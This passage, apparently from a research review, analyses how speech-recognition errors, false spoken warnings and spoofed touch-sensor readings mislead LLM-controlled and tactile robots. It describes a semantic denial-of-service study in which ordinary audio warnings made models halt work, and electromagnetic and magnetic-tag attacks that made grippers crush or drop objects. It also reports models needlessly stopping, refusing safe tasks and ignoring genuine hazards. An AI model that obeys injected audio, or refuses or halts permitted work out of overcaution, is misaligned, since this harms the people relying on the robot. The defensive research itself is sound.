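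One plausible explanation is that a safeguard reacts to a dangerous word, and a garbled word no longer triggers it even though the rest of the sentence still conveys the plan. The potential damage depends on how cautious the model was beforehand. In the original *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests, the most cautious agent rejected only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks, so recognition errors could have lowered its rejection rate by at most 10 percentage points. The leading models in EmbodiSafety almost never approved a harmful request, so recognition errors could do much more damage there.

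Both benchmarks focus on hazardous requests. In a home, it is presumably more common for an error to turn a harmless request into something else. The usual measure of recognition quality is word error rate, the number of words a recognizer substitutes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It is a poor guide to how often requests are changed in this way, because it counts a wrong "the" as much as a missing "not".

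*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, October 2026) measured how errors in automatic speech recognition (ASR) affect a language model's choice of software action. Three recognizers transcribed 594 spoken requests, and for each transcript the model had to choose the right action, or correctly choose none. It was right 82.3% of the time with correct transcripts, and 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% of the time with the recognizers' transcripts, which had word error rates of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1% respectively.

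Word error rate ranked the three recognizers correctly, but it doesn't show which kinds of error lead to wrong actions. The middle columns of the next table give the number of transcripts with each kind of error, across all three recognizers, and how many of those transcripts led to a wrong action. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the team inserted a single error into a correct transcript.

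| What the error affected | Transcripts | Wrong actions | Share | Accuracy lost to one planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 42 | 20 | 48% | 25.7 points |
| Number | 104 | 35 | 34% | 21.9 points |
| Name of a person, place or product | 128 | 37 | 29% | 17.1 points |
| Words that select the action | 87 | 23 | 26% | 12.4 points |
| Other details of the request | 159 | 29 | 18% | 9.5 points |
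| Function word, such as "the" | 201 | 19 | 9% | 2.9 points |
| Other words with no role in the action | 236 | 17 | 7% | 1.4 points |

Function-word errors were almost five times as common as negation errors but were followed by slightly fewer wrong actions. Fixing most of the function-word errors would greatly improve the word error rate but make the robot hardly any safer.

A transcript can contain several errors, and the same failure then appears in more than one row, so the observed count of 20 out of 42 does not prove that the negation caused all 20 failures. To separate the effects, the team took 210 requests that could carry every kind of error and planted one error at a time, matching the type of edit. Negation errors turned 58 correct actions into wrong ones and, by luck, 4 wrong actions into correct ones, for a net loss of 54 out of 210, or 25.7%. Results were similar with a second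 language model, with net losses of 23.3 points from negation errors and 3.3 from function-word errors.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "Do not turn on the burner under the pan." If the speech recognizer drops "not", the word error rate is one in nine, or 11%, and the robot lights the burner. Mishearing "the pan" as "a pan" gives the same error rate, but the robot still correctly leaves the burner alone.

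A filter that checks the transcript would detect only an ordinary cooking request, and anyone reading the log would conclude that the robot had followed its instructions. If there were oil in the pan and nobody was watching, the result could reach S4 on Feng and colleagues' severity scale, a level that includes an imminent risk of harm. If this were the recognizer's only error in 900 words the household spoke to the robot that day, its word error rate would be about 0.1%.

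Evidence on prohibitions like this one is limited, because the correct response was to do nothing for only 54 of the 594 requests. The model handled 48 of these properly with correct transcripts and 44 to 46 with the speech recognizers' transcripts.

### Correcting the transcript or asking the speaker

Software can try to repair a transcript before the planner acts on it. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) describes a corrector for an Alexa assistant that helps with cooking and home improvement. The recognizer supplies up to five candidate transcripts, and the corrector uses a language model and the context of the task to recover what the user wanted. Correction is needed even with a good recognizer, because in a sample of conversations from 2023, only 4.1% of utterances contained an error but 18.2% of conversations contained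 at least one.

Language models also compensate for errors without a separate corrector, with mixed results. *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) reports a pilot with the tabletop robot Haru in which 95 of 396 exchanges contained speech-recognition errors, partly because the participants were not native English speakers. The language model still mostly stayed on topic, and there was no significant link between errors in its input and errors in its replies. But the language-model planner that Wang, Su and Xiong tested lost 7 to 10 points of accuracy when reading faulty transcripts; recovering the right number is much harder than staying on topic in a chat.

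Correction should work best when an error produces an odd sentence. "Do turn on the burner under the pan" is an ordinary request, and in the middle of a recipe it may be the most likely one. A corrector that favors likely requests could even remove a "not" that the recognizer had transcribed correctly. If the five candidate transcripts disagree about that word, picking the most plausible one discards the only sign of a possible error.

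The robot could ask for clarification instead, but it needs a rule for when to ask. Latif and colleagues argue that voice agents' failures now come more from lacking a separate step for deciding whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent than from mishearing. They cite an analysis that attributed 79% to 90% of voice-agent failures to the agent's behavior. However, misheard values were the largest gap between speech and text in *SpeechGym*, which suggests that mishearing is still an important cause.

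Their rule follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is what an authorized person wanted, *G* the benefit of getting it right, *C* the cost of getting it wrong, and *k* the cost of bothering the user with a question. Acting has an expected value of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking is worth *G* − *k*, assuming the answer settles the matter. Acting is therefore at least as good as asking when

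*p* ≥ 1 − *k* / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the penalty for asking a question is 1. If the penalty for bringing the wrong cup is 2, the robot should act without asking when it is at least 91.7% sure. If the penalty for wrongly lighting a burner is 990, it needs to be 99.9% sure, so in practice it would nearly always ask, and "Shall I turn the burner on?" would expose the missing "not". With a request to stop, asking carries a large penalty because the arm keeps moving in the meantime. Once *k* reaches *G* + *C*, the robot should halt without asking.

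High confidence in the transcript is not enough to pass the threshold, because *p* is the probability that three conditions all hold: the person was addressing the robot, had the authority to make the request, and said what the recognizer reported. If each is 97% likely and they are independent, *p* is only about 91.3%, slightly below the threshold even for the cup. An overconfident recognizer also makes *p* too high, so if it assigns high confidence to a wrong transcript, the robot will take the wrong action.

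Latif and colleagues tested decision layers of this kind on recorded audio, including recordings from wearable devices. The share of overheard side talk that the system acted on fell from 41% to between 7% and 10%, while it still served 83% to 85% of valid requests. The rate for valid requests assumes that clarifying questions succeed, but real users may mishear the question or answer it vaguely.

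### Microphones, rooms and moving robots

Most of the speech in the safety comparisons came from a synthesizer. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their synthetic recordings through Whisper, a speech recognizer, and discarded any in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. This sensibly keeps misheard words from being mistaken for poor judgment, but it also removes the speech that would be hardest for a household robot to recognize. Wang, Su and Xiong used synthetic speech in English only.

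A speech recognizer's accuracy on clean speech is a weak guide to its accuracy in a room with a robot. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) found that recognizers with similar scores on standard tests differed widely under conditions typical of human-robot interaction, including in how often they produced words nobody had said. Förster and Holthaus (2025), in an editorial on speech problems in robots, mention the robot's own noise and microphones placed behind covering materials. A robot that recognizes speech well while standing still may therefore do worse once its motors are running, when a misheard instruction can do the most damage.

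*Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) also describes how an agent can mistake a bystander's words for its user's, or miss the start of a correction because someone else is talking. If a person says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and noise covers the second half, the request still sounds complete. Latif and colleagues cite a paired test of the bystander problem that changes the speaker but keeps the words the same. An audio model that chose the right tool in 96% to 97% of ordinary cases correctly stayed silent in only 1% of cases where the same command came from a different person.

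These comparisons also don't show how a wrong word affects a moving machine. VoxSafeBench scores answers, and Wang, Su and Xiong score whether a software command matches the request. Neither measures how far an arm travels before someone notices the mistake. Researchers have begun to use spoken control on real arms, but on a very small scale. In a November test reported in *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026), the voice interface of a wheelchair-mounted arm handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly, and the paper's first author spoke all 60.

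## Experiments with false spoken alarms

A speech recognizer can drop a "not" by accident, but people can also cause recognition errors on purpose. Security researchers demonstrated such attacks years before language models began directing robots.

### Attacks on speech recognition, 2015 to 2024

*Safety in Embodied AI* lists attacks on speech recognizers and speaker verifiers. Researchers attacking speech recognizers typically made audio that sounded like mere noise or music to people but that the software transcribed as a command. Those attacking speaker verifiers used synthetic or imitated voices to pass as an authorized user. Some attacks fed an audio file directly into the software, while others played the sound aloud to a microphone.

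These attacks were fragile. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found in *SoK* (2020) that audio crafted to fool one model almost never fooled another. Wang, Kang and colleagues still report in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) that the attacks work inconsistently in the physical world, partly because rooms, devices and distances differ.

Few researchers traced such an attack to a robot's movements, partly because of how they defined the field. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reviews weaknesses in the recognizer itself and excludes work that uses sound to attack other systems. Within that scope, an attack succeeds once the transcript contains the attacker's words. Few robots of the time accepted free-form speech, so there was probably little to test. That reason no longer holds, but Wang, Kang and colleagues report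 that researchers still seldom trace attacks from speech to actions with outside consequences.

### Ordinary warnings in place of crafted sound

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (April 2026) measured how often false safety warnings made a robot's language model stop work. The spoken warnings were short and ordinary, and a speech recognizer should transcribe them correctly, so the attack needed no crafted sound. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, usually by overloading it. This version is "semantic" because it works through the meaning of the words.

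The robot was simulated. At each decision, a model received a generated picture of a household scene, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript containing the false warning. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping, alerting a person or only acknowledging a message. The team tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B with 15 warnings in English and Chinese. Some warnings were commands to stop, and others were reports of a hazard.

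The model received speech in three ways. In the first, the owner's instructions and all other speech shared one transcript. The second added labels marking the owner as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. In the third, the owner's instructions arrived as text through a separate channel.

The study has two outcome measures. Its attack success rate counts hard stops, where the model chooses to halt completely. Its disruption rate also counts needless alerts to people and replies that acknowledge the warning without advancing the task.

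### Why the rates run from 2% to 98%

The study's best-known figure is a 98.3% rate of hard stops, but its pooled rates are far lower because they include different trials.

| Trials included | Hard stops, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| All warnings and all prompts, each route separately | 2.2% to 14.0% |
| All warnings, with a prompt that trusts audio | 9.6% to 40.4% |
| The six most effective warnings, one per trial | 38.3% to 74.2% |
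| The same six, three different warnings per trial | 79.2% to 98.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the peak rate. A single warning from the strongest six stopped that model in 74.2% of trials, so adding more warnings accounts for only the last 24 percentage points. Most of the increase comes from selecting effective warnings and, apparently, from leaving out the defensive prompts.

Neither the pooled rates nor the peak rate is an estimate of how often a robot in someone's home would stop. The pooled rates include weak warnings that an attacker would discard, and reaching the peak rate would require an attacker who already knows what works on that model. With the trusting prompt and no false warning, models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the warnings clearly had an effect.

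The paper is not always consistent about these figures. Its introduction associates the peak with extended conversations, but the highest hard-stop rate in its four-turn conversations was 87.0%, for Qwen3-VL. Averaging its phrase-by-phrase results for the shared transcript gives 10.5% to 23.0%, depending on the model, while its pooled results for the same route range from 6.7% to 12.2%. The two sets presumably cover different trials. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) mentions only the peak when it summarizes the study, so later readers may not learn of these discrepancies.

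The route also affected pooled hard-stop rates, which were 4.9% to 14.0% for the two audio routes and 2.2% to 3.9% when the owner had a separate text channel. Steinberg and Gal conclude that models give text labeled as audio the authority of a sensor. However, according to their design description, the false warning was in the audio field on all three routes, while according to their discussion, it was in the owner's text message on the text-channel route. If the design description is right, the result is better evidence for keeping the owner's commands separate from everything else the microphone picks up.

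### Different warnings as corroboration

Two different warnings generally stopped the robot more often than the same warning given twice. The rates were 65.8% and 35.8% for InternVL3.5 and 90.0% and 45.8% for Qwen3-VL. For Gemini 3 Flash they were nearly equal, at 77.5% and 75.0%. Across all four models, with either two or three warnings, different warnings stopped the robot about 1.0 to 2.7 times as often as repeated ones, although the paper's text gives a range of two to eight times.

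Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as corroborating each other, which would be sensible if the warnings were independent. Suppose the odds of a real emergency are 1 to 100, and a warning is ten times as likely in an emergency as at other times. One warning raises the odds to 1 to 10, and a second, independent warning makes them even. If both came from the same loudspeaker, the odds would stay at 1 to 10. A model reading a transcript cannot easily tell whether the warnings are independent.

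The models' written reasoning fits this account. With two different warnings, 63.0% of the responses that chose to stop cited more than one type of signal, compared with 46.1% when the same warning was repeated. But such explanations may not reflect what caused the decision. A simpler possibility is that two different phrases give the attacker two chances to use one the model is sensitive to.

To test that, the team compared pairs of stop commands with pairs that combined a stop command and a hazard report. The mixed pairs caused stops in 31.3% of trials, and the pairs of stop commands did so in 28.0%. Steinberg and Gal say this rules out the simpler explanation as the main one, but a gap of 3.3 percentage points seems too small to show that. They present corroboration itself only as a hypothesis.

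### The cost of distrusting audio

An owner could instruct the model to be more skeptical. The study compared six defensive system prompts with a baseline prompt that tells the model to trust audio. The next table uses the five most effective warnings and averages the results across the four models.

| Instruction in the prompt | Hard stops | Any disruption | Any disruption, lowest to highest model |
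|---|---|---|---|
| Trust audio (baseline) | 67.6% | 72.1% | 45.0% to 96.0% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% | 44.0% to 100.0% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% | 10.8% to 86.0% |
| Be cautious and alert the owner, but do not stop | 24.2% | 53.0% | 25.0% to 100.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% | 14.2% to 100.0% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% | 5.0% to 98.0% |
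| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9.1% | 40.9% | 5.4% to 87.0% |

Telling a model to obey only registered voices did little, which is unsurprising because the model receives speech only as a transcript. The camera check backfired on InternVL3.5, raising its rate of hard stops from 45% to 71%.

Steinberg and Gal argue that the defenses change the form of the disruption without removing it. Their clearest example is Qwen3-VL. When told to distrust audio, it made a hard stop in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task. It also often gave disruptive answers when there was no false warning, so the paper attributes only 31.5 of those 98 percentage points to the attack. On other models, some defenses worked well by both measures. The same instruction cut Gemini 3 Flash's disruption rate from 77% to 5%, although the rate was still 30.7%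 in four-turn conversations.

The more serious problem is that all four models, when told to distrust audio, responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. If someone shouted because a child had reached toward the arm of a robot with that instruction, the robot would probably carry on.

The logic behind this trade-off is strong, because a real warning and a false one can consist of the same words, and a rule based only on the words has to treat them alike. The measurements are weaker. The paper barely explains its test of responses to genuine hazards, and its text gives no comparable figure for the trusting prompt, so the size of the drop is unknown. It also reports that every effective defense suppressed hazard response, but gives figures only for the instruction to distrust audio.

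A model can avoid the trade-off only if it has information beyond the words of the warning. The camera provided some, and warnings that its images could contradict had little effect. The model had no readings from the robot's motors, so it couldn't check a warning about a motor fault.

Removing a model's safety training would not solve the problem either. The team tested a version of Qwen3-VL with most of its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. This version stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original, and was disruptive in 65% to 95% of trials even without an attack. At least in this model, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

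### From a transcript to a robot in a room

Steinberg and Gal typed the warnings into a field labeled as audio rather than playing any sound, assuming that a speech recognizer would have transcribed them correctly. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) passed synthetic speech through a real recognizer to a simulated robot and found that false commands kept their meaning despite transcription errors, which gives the assumption some support. That test reused one transcription of each recording, so it doesn't show how distance, echoes or motor noise would affect the results.

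The pictures were also generated, and most trials ended after one decision, so a hard stop in these results may represent a one-second pause or the end of the job. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, want evaluations to follow an attack through to the final state of the robot's surroundings, which this study could not do.

Some evidence suggests that a model can stay stopped too long. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) had language models direct a humanoid in tests with scripted commands and simulated sensor readings. After the camera was reconnected, GPT-4o-mini sometimes refused commands for up to eight more turns because it relied on an old message that the camera was off. A false alarm that stays in the conversation history could plausibly have the same effect.

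Steinberg and Gal's exact rates are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The tendency toward caution may persist, since newer models still often restricted safe tasks in EmbodiSafety, though that benchmark did not include false spoken alarms.

### Stopping without the language model

Steinberg and Gal conclude that audio should count as untrusted input and that a language model alone should not judge whether a spoken warning is genuine. They recommend, but did not test, checks outside the model, such as verifying the voice before the transcript reaches the model, hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier.

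A robot that obeys only verified voices may ignore a visitor who notices a danger. Recognizing a voice also does not establish what that person may ask for, as Wang, Kang and colleagues point out. A household can limit permission for most commands to a few people, but almost anyone nearby should be allowed to say "stop", which makes false alarms hard to exclude.

The evidence for fixed safety rules is stronger. Bajrami and colleagues gave four models five explicit rules, such as halting when a person is within half a meter, and ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each. No model avoided both rule violations and needless refusals. The three cloud models also took a median of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command, long enough for a robot walking at half a meter per second to cover roughly two to three meters. The team recommends that simple monitors outside the model enforce the hard limits.

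A spoken stop can also bypass the planner. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a robot arm's speech software detects a fixed stop word itself, and it did so in every trial with three speakers. This removes the risk that a language model will override the command. It doesn't prevent false alarms, since a recording of the word would presumably halt the arm too.

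Speech recognition can also miss a genuine request. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of a robot that works in contact with patients, rates an unrecognized request to stop as a high hazard and lists speech-recognition failure among the causes. The analysis recommends separate voice, screen and manual controls, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the user interface.

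### Is a needless stop the safer error?

Some would object that needless stops are merely annoying and matter less than ignored warnings, which can lead to injury. A halt alone is only S2 on Feng and colleagues' severity scale. Steinberg and Gal concede that anyone close enough to play a sound could unplug the robot or block its path, but they note that a compromised transcription service could affect many robots at once.

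A short calculation shows how far the objection goes. Let *q* be the probability that a warning is genuine, *M* the cost of ignoring a genuine one and *S* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

*q* > *S* / (*S* + *M*).

If ignoring a real warning is 999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever *q*, the probability that the warning is real, exceeds 0.1%. In an ordinary home with only occasional warnings, it should therefore stop nearly every time. But with 2,000 false warnings for every real one, *q* falls to about 0.05%, and by the same rule the robot should ignore them all, including the real one. People may start ignoring warnings after fewer false ones than that. Steinberg and Gal warn that operators who see many false alerts will learn to disregard them.

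The size of *S* also depends on what the robot is doing. One of the study's tasks was to bring a walker to a resident, who might try to stand without it if the robot stalled. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that cutting the power brings a conventional machine to a harmless standstill but makes a walking humanoid fall. The humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which requires working motors and a balance controller that no current standard certifies. Steinberg and Gal's simulation had no physical robot that could fall, and "stop" was only a word in the model's output.

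## Laboratory attacks on touch sensors

Attacks on touch are no longer limited to simulation. In 2026, three teams falsified the readings of real touch sensors, and two of them also recorded how a robot responded. Robots use touch to control their grip, so a wrong reading can make them break things even when nobody is attacking them.

### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong grip

A robot that grips by touch repeatedly measures the force at its fingertips and compares the reading with a target. The fingers close a little if the reading is too low and open if it is too high. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) describes a gripper that does this 100 times a second with force sensors costing less than $5.

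The target force has to lie between two limits. The object slips if the force is below the lower limit, which is roughly the object's weight divided by the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the fingers hold its surface. Beveridge and Nayar (2026) explain in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* that soft objects need less force than this formula implies, because they flatten against the fingers and the larger contact area adds grip. Force above the upper limit damages the object, though the damage may be only a bruise or a dent.

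For a 39-gram piece of tofu, Han's gripper measured lower and upper limits on grip force of 0.5 and 1.3 newtons (N), where one newton is about the weight of 100 grams. Suppose a controller aims for 0.9 N, halfway between them, but poor calibration makes the sensor read 0.5 N too low. When the sensor shows 0.9 N, the true force is 1.4 N and the tofu gives way. If the sensor instead reads 0.5 N too high, the fingers stop at a true force of 0.4 N and the tofu slips out. For a copper block of about 800 grams, the limits are 2.9 and 7.6 N, so a controller aiming halfway between them would stay within the limits despite either error.

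Errors of about this size do occur. Han's calibrated sensor was off by roughly 1 N during fast squeezing and releasing, and by less than 0.5 N in firm contact. A more precise controller would not correct these errors, because it would only bring the wrong reading closer to the target.

A robot that measures each object's limits with its own sensor has some protection against a constant error in that sensor. Han's gripper loosens its hold until the object starts to slip, records the reading at that moment and tightens again. If the sensor always reads 0.5 N too high, the recorded limit and later readings are both 0.5 N too high, so the errors should largely cancel. They no longer cancel if the error changes after the robot has measured the limits, for example because the sensor drifts or an attack begins.

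### Three studies compared

The survey *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) listed touch sensors as a target for attack, and the 2026 studies added measurements. In *Phantom Force* (May 2026), Kong, Zhang and Chau used electromagnetic interference, in which a transmitter induces unwanted signals in a sensor's circuits. Wang, Lu and colleagues also used electromagnetic interference in *GhostTac* (August 2026). In *PhantomTac* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead hid magnetic tags on objects that a robot was going to touch.

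A magnetic touch sensor tracks the movement of a magnet inside a soft layer. Pressure changes a resistive sensor's electrical resistance and a capacitive sensor's capacitance, which is its ability to store charge.

| | *Phantom Force* | *GhostTac* | *PhantomTac* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One magnetic fingertip sensor | 15 sensors from eight makers: 14 resistive, one capacitive | Four magnetic models from two makers, one of them used in the robot tests |
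| Robots and tasks | Weights pressed onto the sensor; a simulated arm holding an object | An arm with a dexterous hand: grasping, detecting slips, identifying materials | A small arm moving a carton; a humanoid reaching out until it touches a vase |
| Trials | Not reported | 10 for grasping and 10 for each slip test | 20 per task without an attack; 20 attacked grasps per contact position |
| Distortion | Force reading 9.2 times the true value on average; direction reportedly shifted by 65 degrees | Readings pushed up and down on all 15 sensors; 13 also disabled | About 4.2 N of false force |
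| Effect | Software could no longer identify the weights | Objects crushed or dropped, slips hidden or invented, materials misidentified | Carton crushed or dropped; vase knocked over, or robot withdrew before touching it |

*Phantom Force* is a three-page preliminary study. The ninefold increase it reports is an average with a standard deviation of 8.9, so an attacker could not count on producing a particular reading. The abstract gives the change in direction as 65 degrees, but the results report a mean cosine similarity of 0.56, which corresponds to about 56 degrees. Interference reduced the precision and recall of the classifier that identified the weights from about 95% to zero.

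Kong and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a robot hand crush a fragile object, but their experiments do not show this. In their simulation, the sensor reading falls from about 35 N to almost zero while the real grip stays constant, and they infer that a controller would respond by tightening. Interference on the real sensor raised the force reading on average, which would make a controller grip less firmly. With a reading 9.2 times too high, the fingers in the tofu example would stop at a true force of about 0.1 N and fail to pick it up.

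*GhostTac* shows the physical effects of false force readings. The robot's controller kept the measured force within set limits, so a falsely low reading made it squeeze harder and a falsely high one made it let go. Under attack, the hand deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand, and dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Wang and colleagues report consistent effects in all ten trials. In the slip tests, the software correctly classified ten stable grasps and ten sliding ones before the attack. During the attack, it missed real slips and reported slips that had not happened.

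The *GhostTac* paper also claims 100% success in manipulating sensor readings, but it counts any change larger than the sensor's normal noise as a success. Making the robot hand crush or drop something takes a larger error. The hand visibly squeezed a plastic bottle only when the readings were too low by more than 2.2 kilograms in total, and let go only when they were too high by almost 0.8 kilograms. One sensor registered a false load of about 173 kilograms, but a simple plausibility check should reject such a figure, so moderate errors are probably more dangerous.

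In *PhantomTac*, the arm closed on a carton until its sensor read between 1.3 and 2 N five times in a row, and then lifted. Falsely high readings met this condition before the gripper had a firm hold, and the carton fell on the way. When the tag lowered the readings, the gripper took about 9 seconds instead of 6.5 to reach the threshold, and had crushed the carton by then. The humanoid normally stopped 2.7 seconds into its movement, just after touching the vase. With falsely low readings, it kept pushing, and the vase toppled after about 4.7 seconds.

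*PhantomTac*'s abstract reports an attack success rate above 95% when the robot's grasp was within 8 millimeters of the intended position. Zhang and colleagues measured this rate only for false extra force on the robot arm, so it applies to dropped cartons. They do not say how many attacked trials they ran for the crushed carton or the toppled vase, and the timings seem to describe single runs. Those demonstrations show that the damage is possible but not how often it would happen.

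### Sensors, access and safeguards

*Phantom Force* and *PhantomTac* cover only magnetic sensors. Zhang and colleagues state that their method does not directly apply to purely optical, capacitive or resistive ones. *GhostTac* covers resistive sensors well but includes only one capacitive example. None of the three teams tested a camera-based touch sensor. These sensors also contain electronics, so they may be open to interference too, but nobody has published a measurement.

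The attacks also require different kinds of access. Kong and colleagues worked at very close range. The *GhostTac* attacker must get near the robot, but doesn't touch it, and needs an identical sensor to study beforehand. Using specialized equipment up to three meters away, Wang and colleagues made the robot squeeze a bottle, and they also succeeded through a door and a wall. They expect the effect to weaken when the robot moves quickly. The *PhantomTac* attacker never needs to approach the robot, but must know the sensor model and have brief access to an object, for example while it is in the mail.

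Ordinary electronics can interfere with magnetic touch sensors even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues placed devices such as earbuds and a Bluetooth speaker near magnetic sensors from two makers. One sensor showed no lasting effect, but the other gave persistent false readings, 5.8 to 7.7 times as large as those of the first. A household robot with the second sensor could therefore misjudge its grip when tidying up earbuds.

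No person was in contact with a robot in any of these experiments, and none of the papers describes an independent, safety-rated stop. The humanoid had an "emergency stop", but it was a software response to the same touch reading that the tag had falsified. A separate force limit or stop might have saved the vase. The damage to objects exceeds level S3 on Feng and colleagues' severity scale, because S3 excludes any damage, but the studies provide no evidence about injuries.

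### Learned models and touch

All three teams attacked fixed control rules or small classifiers, not vision-language-action models. Researchers have tested some vision-language-action models with touch, but often with camera-based sensors, so the published attacks hardly overlap with that work.

The closest evidence on these models comes from a test without an attacker. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's touch input with a fixed image of an untouched sensor, equivalent to a false "no contact" reading throughout the task. Their own model's success rate at lifting a simulated can fell from 88% to 0%. Three other vision-language-action models with touch lost only 5% to 15% of their original success rates on the same task, and one of them did better on a second task with the false input than with the real input.

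A false touch reading can therefore disable one model and barely affect another. A model that ignores touch is hard to fool with false readings, but touch sensing also gives it no protection. On a real arm, the model in *TacInno* averaged 70.5% over four tasks with working touch and 40.0% with the false input. A version trained without touch scored 51.5%, so the model that had learned to rely on touch did worse with false input than the one that never had touch.

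A force controller with a fixed target would tighten its grip when the touch signal shows no contact, but a vision-language-action model may not, because it reproduces whatever movements its training linked to that input. The model in *TacInno* reached the can and then failed to lift it. Li and colleagues scored task success but not grip force, so it remains unclear whether a false "no contact" signal would make such a model crush anything.

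Training can make a model less dependent on touch. The model in *CoTacWAM* (2026) was trained partly with missing inputs. Without touch, it completed 60% of wiping trials, compared with 80% with all its inputs, and 55% of tofu-grasping trials, compared with 85%. The test did not include false touch readings.

Even genuine readings can mislead a model. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), some collisions happened where the touch sensor could not detect them. In other trials, models reacted to incidental contact that gave little information about the state of the task, and on one task this made them stop too early. Both models with touch did worse on that task than the vision-only models they were based on.

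### Proposed defenses

Kong and colleagues leave defenses to future work. Wang and colleagues suggest shielding, better filters, circuits that cancel interference, and varying the timing of measurements so that an attacker cannot predict it. They also propose checking whether the pattern of pressure across the sensor could come from a real object, because an attacker using their method cannot create false contact at any point they choose. They conclude that these countermeasures significantly reduce the risk, but they give no test results for any of them.

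*PhantomTac* proposes comparing touch readings with measurements from the robot's motors and joints. If the fingertip sensors register a strong force while the gripper's motor is hardly working, the contact is probably false. If they register almost no force while the motor is working hard and the fingers have stopped closing, the robot is probably holding something and should not squeeze harder. If the mismatch lasts for several readings, the robot could raise an alarm, ignore the touch sensor or switch to a cautious mode.

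This check would address both the dropped and the crushed carton, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it, so its rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. They acknowledge that motor and joint signals may be less detailed than touch. An error of 0.5 N is enough to ruin the tofu but may be too small to distinguish from friction in the gripper. Like checks that compare vision with body sense, this one fails if both measurements are wrong in the same direction.

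A simpler safeguard is to cap the gripper's force independently of the fingertip reading. This would limit harm to a person's hand but cannot protect everything the robot picks up. A cap of 5 N, for example, is nearly four times the force the tofu can withstand, and no cap prevents a robot from dropping something.

### What touch can guarantee without an attacker

Accurate touch readings are only part of force safety. In their December 2025 survey of contact-rich robot learning, Zhang, Dai and colleagues call for reliable measurement, a controller that gives priority to force limits when it is uncertain, and a mechanism that enforces hard limits while the robot is moving. A touch sensor can supply only the measurement. If a controller directs a hand to a position slightly inside a hard surface, large forces build up that an accurate sensor can measure but not prevent.

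Mathematical proofs of safety are also limited because the equations that describe a robot's motion change abruptly when it goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking to or sliding along a surface. According to the survey, a proof based on a single smooth function often stops being valid at these transitions, so a task may need several proofs or one that accounts for the type of contact. For learned models, developers have little detailed training data on failures and near misses.

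Han's gripper shows what a guarantee based on touch involves. Its controller estimates how far off its force predictions could be, *u*, and keeps the predicted force at least that far from both limits. For the tofu, the permitted range is therefore 0.5 + *u* to 1.3 − *u* newtons. This range shrinks to nothing when *u* reaches 0.4 N, which is within the error that Han reports for firm contact. The robot did pick up tofu in practice, but a successful trial gives much weaker assurance than a guarantee.

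Han proves that the force stays within its limits with a certain probability, but only if the sensor and the model of the object are as accurate as the software estimates. The software estimates the sensor's error from how closely the current signal resembles the calibration data. If an attack produced an ordinary-looking signal, the estimated error would be small and the controller would not become more cautious. In the experiments, the safety margin was one standard deviation, which would cover only about 68% of errors if they followed a normal distribution.

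### Touch in public safety benchmarks

At least one public safety benchmark now gives robot models touch input. *SoftVTBench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in July, simulates an arm that has to move soft objects such as bakery items. A trial counts as a safety success only if the robot completes the task without dropping the object or deforming it beyond a limit set for that object. The simulator measures the deformation directly, and the model does not receive this measurement.

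The team trained one version of π0.5 with touch and one without. In tests with different soft objects, both completed the task at similar rates (71.8% with touch and 70.4% without), but safety success was 35.6% with touch and 21.4% without. In tests that varied the layout instead, safety success was 44.6% with touch and 32.6% without. Even with touch, the robot dropped or over-squeezed the object in many trials that a conventional benchmark would count as successes.

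Touch may not explain all of the improvement. The version with touch could set its gripper to any width, while the vision-only version could only open or close it. Jing and colleagues chose this design to avoid giving the vision-only version indirect information about contact, but finer control of the gripper could reduce squashing on its own. Testing a version with continuous control and no touch would separate the two effects.

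*SoftVTBench* reports no trials with false touch readings. In the coverage grid for the household robot, it would change the entries for fingertip force, and for fingertip force paired with the camera or the joints, from "none" to "received". *TactiDex* (2026), another benchmark that uses touch, has a safety score that requires the peak error in contact force to stay below 3 N. As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to falsify a robot model's touch readings and score whether it then behaves safely.

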